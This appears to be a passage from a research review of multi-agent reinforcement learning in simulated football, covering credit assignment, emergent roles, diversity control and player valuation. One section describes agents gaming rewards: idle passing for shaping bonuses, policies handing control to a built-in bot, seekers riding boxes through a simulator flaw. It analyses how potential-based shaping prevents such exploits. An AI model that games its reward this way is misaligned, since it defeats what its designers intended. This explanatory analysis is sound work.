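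Most research on credit assignment does not use full matches. In 2024, Song and colleagues noted that most studies using the simulator tested their methods on academy scenes with one to five learning players, and the 2026 studies by Jo and colleagues and by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also used small scenes. Such scenes take little compute and isolate a particular kind of cooperation, but their results predict performance in full matches poorly. QMIX won 87% of the time with three attackers but never won with ten outfield players. Smit and colleagues found a similar gap in their own simulator, where players trained in a four-player game won less often in the 22-player game than players trained in the 22-player game from the start.

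## When do identical players take on different roles, and do roles help?

When ten outfield players run copies of one network, none of them is assigned a role such as defender or striker. Whether they develop roles depends partly on how a role is defined. A role has to last, whereas a position is only a place on the pitch. A striker who runs back to help is briefly in a defender's position but is still a striker. Chasing a loose ball is a momentary task that falls to whoever is nearest. Physical differences can lead to roles, since a large, slow robot may do best in goal, but players with identical bodies can also have different roles.

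A strict test of whether two players have taken on different roles is to put each in exactly the same situation and compare what they do. If one heads back to its own goal and the other goes for the ball, they differ in policy as well as in where they play on the pitch.

### Roles agreed before the match

RoboCup teams had roles long before players could learn them. Stone's *Layered Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (1998) describes the roles in CMUnited, a team he built with Manuela Veloso and others. Players could coordinate freely before the match and at half-time, but during play all 22 players shared one unreliable channel. CMUnited therefore settled as much as possible in advance, in what Stone calls a locker-room agreement. Each player had an identical copy of the agreement, which listed the team's formations, the roles in each formation and the rules for changing them.

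Each role had a home position, a surrounding area in which the player could choose where to stand, and a larger area that the player could not leave without giving up the role. The role also determined which teammates the player considered passing to. No role belonged to a particular player. On CMUnited's real robots, when robot A chased the ball into robot B's area, B moved to the place A had left. In the simulator, the agreement ranked the roles within each group, such as the defence, and a player that wasn't following the ball switched only to a role more important than its own.

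The whole team could also change formation without a message. If CMUnited was losing by more goals than there were minutes left, it switched from four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards (4-4-2) to 3-3-4. If it was winning by more goals than minutes left, it switched to 8-2-0. Every player knew the score and the time, so they all switched together. When a single player decided on a change, teammates who missed the announcement could learn of it later, because each message included the sender's current formation and when the sender had adopted it. When the goalkeeper announced a change once, fewer than half its teammates heard it directly, but the whole team had changed after an average of 3.4 seconds.

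The agreement also included set plays, which are plans for situations such as corners. A corner needed five players in particular places, and each player could work out for itself which assignment required the least running.

Stone tested these ideas against a team with the same skills but rigid positions and no set plays, over 38 games for each version:

| CMUnited version | Won | Lost | Goals |
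|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible positions and set plays | 34 | 1 | 223–82 |
| Set plays only | 28 | 5 | 187–108 |
| Flexible positions only | 26 | 6 | 157–87 |

Both teams had eleven roles in a 4-4-2 formation, so these games show that flexible roles beat rigid ones, but not that having roles beats having none. They also don't separate the benefit of swapping roles from the benefit of moving with the ball within a role.

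Later researchers tried to have the players learn who should take which role. *Off-Policy General Value Functions to Represent Dynamic Role Assignments* (Abeyruwan, Seekircher and Visser, 2014) describes one attempt in RoboCup's 3D league. A hand-written rule assigned the striker role to the robot best placed to reach the ball. Every two seconds, each of the other robots except the goalkeeper chose one of twelve positions, most of them defined relative to the ball. The robots earned rewards for goals and for moving the ball forwards, and were penalised for bunching together.

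With three robots a side, one of the two learning algorithms outperformed a hand-tuned role assignment after only 40 games, but neither algorithm matched it with five or seven a side. In the smallest game, the striker rule left at most two robots with a choice of role, so they had little to coordinate. In larger teams, several robots chose at once without telling each other their choices, and about 200 games of practice were probably too few. The learned assignment still helped with five a side, where the team's share of wins against one strong opponent rose from 30% to 50%.

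### What copies of one network can do

DeepMind's humanoids showed that copies of one network can divide the work as long as they observe different things. They can even produce something close to a goalkeeper. If the shared policy amounts to "stay near your own goal when all your teammates are further forward", somebody always guards the goal, although which player does so may change.

This stops working when the players' observations are the same. Suppose two copies are in identical situations and each independently goes for the ball with probability p. The probability that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. With five copies, the maximum is about 41%, reached when each goes one time in five. Two players with different policies can ensure that exactly one goes if one always goes and the other always stays.

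Exact ties are rare in football, where one player is nearly always slightly closer to the ball. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a game in which agents must break an exact tie. Four agents start at a crossroads with food at the end of each corridor. Each sees only the few squares around it, which look the same to all four, and the best result requires each to take a different corridor. Copies of one network did badly. Giving each copy its player number as an extra input helped, but agents with partly separate networks learned faster and found more food.

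Bettini and colleagues also argue that a team of copies can't develop a goalkeeper in football, because all of its players must act alike in the same situation. This is true if a goalkeeper is a particular player who heads back to their own goal from anywhere on the pitch. But the claim is too strong if it covers goalkeeping in general, because copies that all follow the rule "if you are the rearmost player, stay back" would also keep the goal guarded.

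One of their own experiments shows that copies can pick up lasting differences from the circumstances of a match. They trained five-a-side teams with three kinds of body: a big, slow goalkeeper, medium defenders and small, fast attackers. The players always started in the same formation, with the goalkeeper at the back, and copies of one network learned to infer what to do from where they started. When the researchers lined the players up in random order instead, the copies all played the same way regardless of their bodies, while players with partly separate networks kept their roles. But the players' observations didn't include their own body size, so the copies had little besides their starting positions to indicate which role to play. Copies that received this information might have kept their roles.

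### Rewarding players for being recognisable

In CDS, the method that Li and colleagues built on QPLEX, the team earns a bonus when an observer could tell from a player's behaviour which player it was. The bonus is an estimate of

I(τ; id) = H(τ) − H(τ | id)

Here τ is everything a player sees and does in an episode, id is its player number, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two players each run down the left or right wing in every attack. If one always runs left and the other always runs right, you can identify each player from its runs, and I is 1 bit. If both always run left, I is zero. It is also zero if each picks a wing at random, because the team's behaviour varies but you can't use it to tell the players apart. The bonus therefore favours consistent differences over random ones.

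In practice, the bonus has two main parts. One rewards a player for favouring actions that its teammates would be less likely to choose after the same history. The other rewards it for reaching situations that are easier to predict if you know the player's number.

Copies of one network have limited room to express such differences, so CDS also splits each player's value function:

Qᵢ(a | τ) = Q_shared(a | τ) + Q_own,ᵢ(a | τ)

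Suppose that after some history the shared part assigns 0.5 to chasing the ball and 0.4 to running into space. If one player's own part adds 0.2 to running into space, that player makes the run while its teammates chase. Training penalises large values in the players' own parts, so the players should differ only where it helps. In a game where players search four rooms for dots, their own parts had the most influence on which room each went to, and the shared part had more influence on how they searched once inside.

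The three football scenes on which CDS beat QPLEX were an attack by three players against a defender and goalkeeper, the same attack on a full pitch, and a hard counterattack. Over five training runs, CDS also won more often on average in all three than QMIX, MAVEN and EOI, another method that encourages individuality. Li and colleagues tuned the bonus on the first scene, so the other two are better evidence. In the counterattack, one player drew away the defenders and the goalkeeper while the ball crossed the penalty area to another, who scored. The first player acted as a decoy, like the one in the three-player attack, and learned to do so without its own reward for drawing opponents away.

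Li and colleagues then tested the method in the counterattack with parts of it removed. Without the bonus, the team did noticeably worse. Without the penalty on the players' own parts of the network, it did only about as well as MAVEN, which suggests that too much difference hinders cooperation. When they kept the bonus but went back to a fully shared network with player numbers as inputs, the team did worse than plain QPLEX. So although a player number in principle allows the copies to behave differently, it wasn't enough here for them to learn useful differences.

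These results show that encouraging players to behave differently can help a small group attack, but they are weaker evidence of lasting roles. The scenes are short and players start each one from set places, so a player who always runs down the left may do so only because it starts there. Li and colleagues didn't test whether players would keep their behaviour over a whole match.

Two related methods, both tested on StarCraft battles in which each unit is an agent, use the word "role" more loosely. In the first, *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a shared network turns each unit's current observation into three numbers that represent its role and determine its policy. One extra training objective makes a unit's role recognisable from its behaviour over time. Another pushes any two units either to have similar roles or to behave differently. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven,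 the roles first grouped the soldiers by location and later by health. The healthiest moved forward to take the enemy's fire, and the injured fell back.

ROMA did better than QMIX and the other methods in these tests, especially in battles with more than ten units. Most of the gain came from the objective that encouraged units to specialise. But a soldier's role changed as soon as the soldier was hurt, and another soldier with the same observations would have drawn its role from the same distribution. These roles are closer to momentary tasks than to a permanent position such as goalkeeper. RODE, a later method from some of the same researchers, groups actions with similar effects and treats each group as a role. A unit chooses a role and, for the next few steps, can take only that role's actions.

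### Measuring and setting the differences between players

Anyone who wants to know whether diversity helps has to measure it first. Balch's social entropy treats a player who differs slightly from the rest exactly like one who differs completely. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, corrected this by comparing the robots' responses to the same situations. Robots count as alike if their difference is at most h, and the new measure adds up the entropy over all values of h:

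S = ∫ H(h) dh, for h from 0 to 1

Bettini and colleagues use a simpler measure, system neural diversity (SND). They take a large set of observations, calculate what each player would do in every one of them, and average the differences over all pairs of players:

SND = average over pairs i, j and observations o of W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If two players' actions are equally variable, it equals the distance between their average actions. Two players that run copies of the same network score zero, even if they stand far apart on the pitch.

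Two teams can have the same SND but different scores on Balch's measure. Suppose one team has four identical outfield players and a goalkeeper who differs from each of them by 0.5. Four of the ten pairs differ, so the SND is 4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.2. A team of five players who all differ from one another by 0.2 also has an SND of 0.2. Balch's measure gives about 0.36 for the first team and 0.46 for the second, because the second has no identical players. Neither number alone would show that the first team has a goalkeeper. To identify such a role, Bettini and colleagues looked at the distance between each pair of players separately.

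They then used the measure to set the amount of diversity in advance, with a method called Diversity Control (DiCo). Each player's policy is the sum of a shared part and a scaled deviation of its own:

πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (target SND / current SND) × dᵢ(o)

Here dᵢ is player i's deviation, and the current SND is the diversity of the deviations before scaling. If the current SND is 0.4 and the target is 0.2, every deviation shrinks by half. Unlike the bonus in CDS, this scaling adds nothing to the reward, so players can't earn more by being different at the expense of winning. The target fixes the average difference between players, but how that difference is distributed depends on training. The players may all become slightly different, or one may become very different while the others stay alike.

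### Football with a fixed amount of diversity

Bettini and colleagues tested DiCo in a simple top-down football game. In one version, players could move the ball only by running into it, and in the other they could also turn and kick. Every player could observe the whole pitch. A match ended at the first goal or after 50 seconds. All players received the same reward, for goals and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. They first learned to score on an empty pitch and then faced hand-written opponents of increasing strength. A score of 1 means the trained team scored in every match, and −1 means the opponents did.

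In the two-a-side game, teams of identical players did worst once the opponents appeared. Both players usually chased the ball, and when they lost it, nobody was back to defend. Players with no limit on their differences did better, and those with the right target for how much to differ did best. In the version without kicking, a target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. With kicking, the best target was 0.75, partly because players had more actions in which to differ. In one example from the diverse teams, a player runs straight to the opponents' goal while its teammate takes the ball into the corner and sends it across.

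In the five-a-side game without kicking, teams with controlled diversity averaged about 1, compared with 0.75 for teams of identical players. With kicking, controlled diversity again did best. Players with no limit on their diversity became extremely different from one another and failed to learn the game, probably because they shared too little of what they learned about skills such as dribbling.

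A goalkeeper also emerged in both versions of the five-a-side game, although all five players had the same body and received the same reward. In the version without kicking, one player stayed in its goal area and intercepted attackers. The researchers calculated what it would do from each teammate's position, and it still tended to head back towards its goal. Its distance from every teammate was much larger than the distances among the other four. This player therefore passes the strict test. A player who just happens to be at the back would fail it, as would the rearmost member of a team of copies.

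Nobody told the team to have a goalkeeper, but training required the players to differ from one another by a fixed average amount. One way to meet that target while keeping four players similar is to make the fifth very different. The experiment shows that a goalkeeper is a useful way for a team to reach a given amount of diversity. It doesn't show that players with only a team reward would become that diverse on their own, although Balch's much simpler robots did produce goalkeepers without a diversity target.

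Each result comes from only three training runs against one hand-written opponent. Bettini and colleagues say that the team of copies they later used in a final match reached a score of about 1. If the average of 0.75 includes that team, the other two averaged only about 0.63. Diversity may therefore help partly by making training go wrong less often, rather than by making the best team better.

Longer training might also have helped the copies, which trained for 150 million steps. DeepMind's humanoids, also copies, were still crowding around the ball after ten times as many steps and spread out only later, while facing opponents that kept improving. The comparison isn't exact because the humanoids had to learn to walk first, but it suggests that copies can get past crowding.

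In the final comparison, the best diverse five-a-side team played the best team of copies 10,000 times. Neither had met such an opponent in training. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches, had more of the ball and spent more time in the opponent's half. Its lead may be larger than that figure suggests, because some of the other matches may have been goalless draws. The 10,000 matches compare these two teams precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about which training method would produce the better team if training were repeated. Finding that out would take many more training runs.

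### When specialists are worth having

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) proves that, for teams that divide their effort among several tasks, whether different roles help depends on the curvature of the functions that turn effort into reward. For example, suppose two players each have one unit of effort to divide between attack and defence. Each task's score is the sum of the two players' contributions, and the team's result is the lower of the two scores, because the team needs both.

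| A player's contribution to a task | Both split their effort equally | One attacks and one defends |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its effort | 1 | 1 |
| Its effort squared | 0.5 | 1 |
| The square root of its effort | 1.41 | 1 |

Specialists do better in the second row, where half effort achieves only a quarter as much as full effort. Two all-rounders do better in the third row, where the first bit of effort achieves the most.

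Goalkeeping is more like the second row. If two players each guard the goal half the time without coordinating, the goal is empty a quarter of the time and both players are in it another quarter. One permanent goalkeeper avoids both problems and frees the other player. Foraging is closer to the first row because each robot's deliveries simply add to the total. This fits Balch's finding that the most varied foraging teams were not the best.

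Teams need specialists less when players can see their teammates. If the two players can see each other, one can stay back whenever the other goes forward, so two players with the same policy can guard the goal as reliably as a specialist. Different policies should therefore matter most when players can't tell what their teammates are about to do, or when a job takes so long to learn that it isn't worth teaching to everyone.

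Differences between players can also do harm. CDS was no better than the existing methods in two of its six StarCraft battles, which Li and colleagues attribute to those battles requiring every unit to behave alike. Wang and colleagues found that QMIX learned faster with one shared network than with a separate network for each unit. In Bettini and colleagues' games, teams did best with an intermediate amount of difference, which varied from game to game. A designer has to find that amount by training the team several times with different targets.

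### Losing a specialist

A team that depends on a specialist is also vulnerable if that player drops out. If each player on a team of five specialists has a 5% chance of failing during a match, the team has a 23% chance of losing at least one role. A team of interchangeable players would be short-handed just as often, but a teammate could take over the most important job.

Stone argued against rigid roles partly because a robot might fail. Every CMUnited player knew every role, so a defender could move into a more important position that had become vacant. A set play could also go ahead with one role unfilled, as long as somebody took the kick. A team of identical players could fill a vacant role without an agreement, because if the rearmost player disappeared, the next one back would become the rearmost. This would work only if the policy had learned to respond to who is on the pitch rather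 than to a cue such as where each player started.

Bettini and colleagues' goalkeeper would probably be harder to replace. The measurements that identify it as a specialist also show that its teammates would act differently in its place, so nothing suggests that one of them would stay in goal if it were removed. The researchers did not test this by removing a player.

They did test another kind of disruption, outside football. Two connected agents of different sizes had to pass through two gaps, one of which became too narrow for the larger agent. Agents with separate networks learned which gap each should take. They still passed through when the gap widened and later narrowed again, whereas copies failed about half the time whenever the gap was narrow. The agents could not observe their own sizes, which put the copies at a disadvantage, and neither agent ever had to do the other's job. The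 experiment is evidence that specialists can remember how to handle a familiar problem, but not that they can cover for a missing teammate. To replace a lost goalkeeper, an outfield player would need to have practised in goal, and training that rewards players for keeping to their own specialities gives them little reason to practise there.

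## Do teammates exploit the scoring rules together?

Players can find ways to earn reward that have little to do with good football. Sometimes one player can do this alone, as when a RoboCup goalkeeper kicks and catches the ball to carry it around the penalty area. A joint exploit earns reward only if several players take part. In collusion, agents coordinate against somebody, such as a rival or the people who set the rules. For example, two opposing teams might stop tackling each other so that both can collect more reward.

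Collusion requires agents whose interests conflict with somebody else's. A joint exploit can come straight out of ordinary training on a team reward.

### How idle passing could pay

Suppose a team gets a reward of 1 for each goal and 0.05 for each completed pass. Two defenders who complete sixty passes to each other in their own half earn 3, as much as three goals. In a Google Research Football match of 3,000 steps, that takes only one pass every 50 steps.

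Teammates can learn to keep passing to each other instead of attacking, without any agreement or plan. Suppose a goal earns the team 1 and a completed pass earns 0.05. The player with the ball can attack, which scores 10% of the time and otherwise loses the ball, or pass, which succeeds 95% of the time. At first, players A and B both always attack, for an expected reward of 0.1. If A passes and B then attacks, the expected reward is 0.95 × (0.05 + 0.1), or about 0.14, so A learns to pass first. B learns to pass back for the same reason. Once both always pass, they complete 19 passes on average before losing the ball, for an expected reward of 0.95. Each change raises the reward of both players, and neither has to know what the other is trying to do.

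Individual rewards would make it harder for two players to start passing back and forth. If each player earned reward only for its own goals and passes, A would give up an attack worth 0.1 for a pass worth about 0.05, and would gain nothing from B's attack. Passing would benefit A only if B returned the ball. If both always passed, possession would be worth about 0.49 to the player who had it, so the habit would be stable once established. But both players would have to start at around the same time, which a team reward makes unnecessary.

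Lin and colleagues gave TiZero the same 0.05 for a pass, but only in the build-up to a goal, so passing without scoring earned nothing. A team could still add unnecessary passes to the build-up to earn more reward. There is little sign that TiZero did this, since its 19 passes per match were worth at most 0.95, compared with 3.4 for its goals.

### Exploits by a single player

In a well-known story, a football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to hover beside it and touch it as often as possible. The story is usually linked to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which showed how badly designed shaping rewards cause such "bugs", and, through that paper, to a RoboCup team built by David Andre and Astro Teller.

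But Andre and Teller (1999) describe no such robot in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, and their scoring would have made hovering nearly worthless. They bred teams of programs by recombining and altering existing ones, and rated each team on a list of achievements in which every item outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Kicking the ball counted for at most a hundredth of a point, while a goal counted for a full point. The robot may have come from an earlier version of the reward, but even then only one player would have been exploiting it.

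Kurach and colleagues found another single-player exploit in Google Research Football. Policies handed control back to the game's built-in bot by using a player-switching action, and the bot then played for them. The researchers removed the action.

Other strange behaviour is probably poor play rather than an exploit. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a collection of reward exploits, includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". When Liu and colleagues trained humanoids without the drill priors, players in two of the three populations rolled along the floor instead of running. In the third, they ran but controlled the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. The game had no rule against handball, and these players were weaker than the ones that learned to run and kick. They had got stuck playing badly rather than finding a way to earn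 reward without playing.

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes similar behaviour in a one-a-side game. When the researchers rewarded simulated robots only for goals, the robots rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. When the researchers added shaping rewards and a penalty for being on the ground, the robots got up and stood still. Standing still is closer to an exploit, because the robots avoided the penalty without playing football, but they would have earned more by walking and scoring. The researchers solved both problems by teaching the robots to get up and to score as separate skills, then combining the two.

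Outside football, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (2019) gives a clearer example of agents using a flaw in a simulator. Hiders and seekers could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and each team shared a reward that depended on whether the seekers could see any of the hiders. The simulator let seekers move a box while standing on it, so they learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders responded by locking the boxes in advance. Box riding benefited the whole team of seekers, but a single seeker could do it without help from teammates.

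### Exploits that need several players

The closest football example to idle passing comes from full Google Research Football matches, where a reward for passing led players to make unnecessary passes and lose the ball. This may have been a mild joint exploit, because every completed pass needs a receiver. But the players may just have passed too often and badly, since two players who had learned to exploit the reward would have kept the ball safe.

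Larger passing rewards would strengthen this incentive. Song and colleagues compiled a list of shaping rewards for the same simulator, including +1 for a successful pass and -1 for a failed one. At a 90% success rate, a pass is worth 0.8 on average before any weighting, nearly as much as a goal. Song and colleagues used rewards like these to build a varied set of policies, then continued training on goals alone so that the shaping rewards would not restrict what the players learned.

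Taking advantage of the built-in opponent's poor handling of offside is harder to classify. If several defenders move up together to do this, they are jointly exploiting the opponent. But the team that beat this opponent learned only from goals scored and conceded, so it was doing what the designers had asked.

Teammates can also develop good joint tactics that nobody programmed. Andre and Teller's team drew with the winner of its group at RoboCup-98 by using an offside trap, in which defenders move up the pitch to leave attackers offside. The trap had evolved in games against the 1997 champions. It usually fails if one defender stays back, yet the eleven players ran separate programs and had never agreed to use it. The evolutionary process favoured teams that did well as a whole. The same process could produce pointless passing if the scoring rewarded passes enough.

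### Where TiZero fails

A team's weaknesses are different from its exploits, because a weakness costs the team reward. Samvelyan searched for TiZero's weaknesses by looking for starting positions from which it plays badly. Each position specified where the ball and the 20 outfield players stood, and play lasted up to 128 steps, or until a goal. Samvelyan compared TiZero with 51 reference policies, made up of 48 versions saved during its training and three built-in bots:

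regret = V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

V is the average result of four attempts, where an attempt counts as 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. If an older version always scores from a position where TiZero never scores or concedes, the regret is 1.

The search divided the pitch into 160 cells and grouped positions by the cell where the ball started. For each combination of cell and reference policy, it stored the position with the highest regret so far. It then repeatedly took a stored position, shifted the players and the ball slightly at random, and kept the new version if the regret was higher.

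From random starting positions, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was the stronger team. From the positions the search found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero about 90% of the time and scored against it about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. In one position, three TiZero defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them and scored.

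The search kept only the positions where TiZero did worst, so these percentages don't describe ordinary matches. They may also be somewhat too high, because each estimate comes from only four attempts, and choosing the highest of many favours positions where TiZero was unlucky. The failures are still real, but they more likely happen because TiZero rarely met such positions in training than because it was exploiting the reward, since an own goal loses the team a point. Opponents could learn to steer the game towards these positions, and Song and colleagues include "exploiter" agents in training to find such weaknesses.

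### Removing the gain from loops

A designer can reward progress without making idle passing pay by using *potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues analysed. The designer gives every state of the game a number, its potential Φ, which estimates how promising that state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 0.2 when A has the ball and 0.3 when B has it further forward, and γ is 0.99. The pass from A to B earns 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.097. The return pass earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.102. Once the second pass is discounted, the round trip costs the pair about 0.004, whereas a flat bonus of 0.05 per pass would have earned them nearly 0.1.

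The same thing happens over a whole match. The team gains a state's potential on arriving there and gives it back on leaving, so only the first and last states count:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

T is the number of steps. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the match, the total extra reward is the same whatever the players do, so it can speed up learning but can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues proved this for a single agent, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the result to games with several players.

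Unless the designer resets the potential to zero when the match ends, a player can do better by holding the ball than by shooting. For example, if time is running out and the team has the ball in a state with a potential of 0.3, a player with a 20% chance of scoring would do better to hold the ball until the end.

Bettini and colleagues used a reward very close to this form. Their teams earned 100 for a goal and 10 for each unit the ball moved closer to the opponents' goal, and lost 10 for each unit it moved away. This is the formula with γ set to 1. If γ is 0.99, moving the ball one unit forward and then back earns a net 0.1, because the loss comes one step later and counts for slightly less. But repeating this forever is worth only about 5, half as much as moving the ball forward once and leaving it there.

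Google Research Football's checkpoint reward avoids loops more simply, by counting each zone only once. Penalizing players for wasting time is riskier. *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a three-a-side game in which a team lost 1 point for every completed pass or step spent standing still, lost 2 for every move, and gained 50 for a goal. Idle passing can't increase a team's reward under these rules. But the penalty for conceding a goal was also 50, which is less than the total penalty for standing still for 60 steps. If a goal ended the game, a team with little hope of scoring would do better to concede at once.

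Potential-based shaping prevents only the exploits that a shaping reward would otherwise create. It can't prevent exploits that come from a flaw in the simulator, a weak opponent or a main reward that favours the wrong behaviour. It also preserves bad outcomes that were already stable. If an idle player can't gain by changing its own behaviour, it still can't gain after shaping, because shaping adds the same total to each of the player's options.

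Making rewards cancel out over a loop also doesn't separate one player's contribution from another's. In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019), a single player trained in a two-a-side game. In addition to the reward for goals, it earned 0.8 whenever its team won the ball and lost 0.8 whenever its team lost it. Winning the ball and then losing it therefore added up to zero, as though having the ball had a potential of 0.8. The player still learned neither to attack nor to defend. When the 0.8 depended only on whether the player itself won or lost the ball, it learned to attack. Under the team reward, much of what it received probably depended on its teammate.

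### When opposing teams can both gain

In a zero-sum game, whatever one team gains, the other loses. Goals normally work this way, but shaping rewards often don't. Suppose both teams earn 0.05 for each completed pass, and goals cancel out on average. The table gives one possible set of rewards, with team A's first:

| | B doesn't tackle | B tackles |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't tackle | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
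| A tackles | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither team tackles, each completes sixty passes while the other waits, and both earn 3. If both tackle, each completes only twenty. Both teams do better with a truce than without one, but each can do better still by breaking it, so teams that learn separately would probably end up tackling. This makes a truce between opponents harder to reach than idle passing between teammates, where every step towards the exploit benefits both players.

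A truce could still emerge if the teams learned to retaliate against tackling. It could also emerge if the designer kept whichever policies earned the most reward against copies of themselves, because two copies that never tackle earn three times as much as two that do. Liu and colleagues' reward for speed towards the ball was not zero-sum either, since players on both teams could earn it at once. But their outer loop selected agents by match results, so a truce that produced more reward without more wins would have given an agent no advantage.

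Lin and colleagues made TiZero's rewards zero-sum by subtracting from each team whatever the other earned. In the table, a truce would then be worth 3 − 3 = 0 to each team, the same as when both tackle. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) applied the same rule to checkpoint rewards, so the defenders lost 0.1 whenever the attackers earned 0.1. This gives opponents a reason to break up idle passing, though the team with the ball can still gain from it. The rule can also have side effects. TiZero's players lost 0.001 for bunching together, so their opponents could gain by drawing them into a crowd.

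There seems to be no well-documented case of collusion in simulated football, either among teammates or between opposing teams. Teammates who share a reward already have the same objective, and the games usually include nobody for them to deceive. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that collusion doesn't happen, because most studies report goals and win rates, and a truce between two teams could look like an evenly matched game with few goals.

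## How can one player's contribution be judged from outside?

Someone watching the three-player attack sees P pass, S score and the decoy run without the ball. Judging the decoy, like computing a difference reward, requires estimating how the attack would have gone without its run, which the match doesn't show. In training, errors in this estimate can average out over millions of games. But an observer often wants a number for comparing players after only a handful of matches.

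A signal that works well for training players can still be useless for rating them. COMA compares each action with the player's own average behaviour, so a player who makes the right decoy run in every attack gets zero credit.

### Valuing every action in match data

Analysts of human football estimate an action's value from records of many other matches. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from measures that valued only shots to expected possession value, which estimates the chance of a goal at every moment of an attack. An action's credit is the change in that value, much as a critic's predictions are used to assign credit in training. If the value depends only on where the ball is, as in the map that Qin and colleagues used for their reward, the decoy's run gets no credit. A 2019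 version also uses the positions of all the players, so its estimate can rise when the defender follows the decoy. But the rise is in the value of the whole possession, so the analyst still has to decide how much of it to credit to the decoy.

Ide and colleagues tried to value the actions of all 22 players directly. They used 95 matches from Japan's J1 League, with the position of every player and the ball, and cut them into 10,308 possessions lasting about 43 hours in total. Every tenth of a second, an attacker without the ball either stands still or moves in one of eight directions. The player on the ball passes, plays a through pass, crosses, dribbles or shoots. Defenders can move or make a defensive action such as a tackle. For an attacker, the value of an action is

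Q = 1.0 × shots − 0.5 × losses + 0.2 × time near goal

Each term is an expected total over the rest of the possession. "Shots" adds up the possession value of the places this player shoots from. If the possession ends without a shot and outside the attacking third, "Losses" is the value to the opponents of winning the ball at that spot. "Time near goal" is the time the ball spends in the attacking third, in tenths of a second.

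Ide and colleagues set the three weights by hand, and the choice matters greatly. On a map like Qin and colleagues', the best possible shot is worth 0.57, less than the 0.6 an attacker earns when the ball stays in the attacking third for three tenths of a second. The values probably measure keeping the ball near goal more than creating chances. Only the shooter earns the shot value, so a decoy that frees a teammate to shoot gets no credit for the shot. When Ide and colleagues raised the last weight from 0.2 to 1.0 in one situation, the highest-valued run changed from backwards to forwards.

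The method is inspired by Markov perfect equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is the best response to everyone else's in each state of the game. Ide and colleagues estimate what usually followed an action when the other players behaved as they did in the recorded matches, rather than computing such an equilibrium. That may differ from what the action caused. For example, a player may run forward because a teammate has just looked up to pass. The tracking data don't show that look, so the run gets credit for an attack that was already promising.

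There is no correct answer to check the values against, so the validation is indirect. An earlier method that treated each player as an independent learner rated running forward as the best option in 99.21% of off-ball situations, which can't be right. Under the new method, the most common direction came top in only 17.63%. The new method avoids that failure, but its varied rankings could still be noise, since picking at random among the nine options would put each of them top about 11% of the time. More encouragingly, in the examples the method favoured a forward run when there was open space ahead and a supporting position when a teammate had already taken that space.

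Ide and colleagues also compared each team's average value with its expected goals for the season. The correlation was 0.29 for the new method and −0.37 for the old one. With only 20 teams, a correlation at least as strong as 0.29 would appear by chance about one time in five. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the method divides credit correctly within a team. Ide and colleagues warn that the values are unreliable for defenders, who all receive the same reward, because the model has no information about factors such as the shape of the defensive line.

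An observer can also look inside simulated players' networks. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses each agent's own estimate of future reward as its contribution. It measures how far two teammates differ by dividing the gap between their estimates by the larger estimate. In tests on StarCraft and a simple particle world, learned credit assignment tended to hurt performance when this measure was above 0.5.

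That may be a useful rule for choosing a training method, but it is poor evidence of who contributed what. VDN, one of the methods tested, learns only the sum of the players' values. Values of 0.5 and 0.1 have the same total as 0.3 and 0.3, and can lead to exactly the same play, yet the measure is 0.8 for the first pair and zero for the second. Counterfactual policy divergence doesn't show who contributed what either, because it measures how strongly a player reacts to a teammate and not what the reaction is worth.

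### Putting players among strangers

Simulated players can play thousands of matches in different teams, which professionals can't easily do. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as cooperating without joint training or an agreed way of communicating. RoboCup began testing it in 2013 with "drop-in" competitions, which *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail.

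In the 2D simulation league, nine entrants each supplied two players. Each side had six of these players, from three entrants, and a standard goalkeeper. An entrant's score was its average goal difference, so an entrant whose players won 3–1 and lost 0–1 scored (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. The players didn't know who their teammates were. The organisers mixed the line-ups so that everybody faced everybody else, in the hope that the effects of good and bad teammates would even out.

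The competition had only seven games. MacAlpine and colleagues later ran all 840 possible line-ups five times each, for 4,200 games, and the ranking changed considerably:

| Entrant | Score after 7 games | Score after 4,200 games |
|---|---|---|
| FCPerspolis | 2.4 (1st) | 3.0 (1st) |
| UT Austin Villa | 0.25 (5th) | 1.7 (4th) |
| WrightEagle | −1.6 (7th) | −6.2 (9th) |
| AUTMasterminds | −2.8 (9th) | 1.7 (3rd) |

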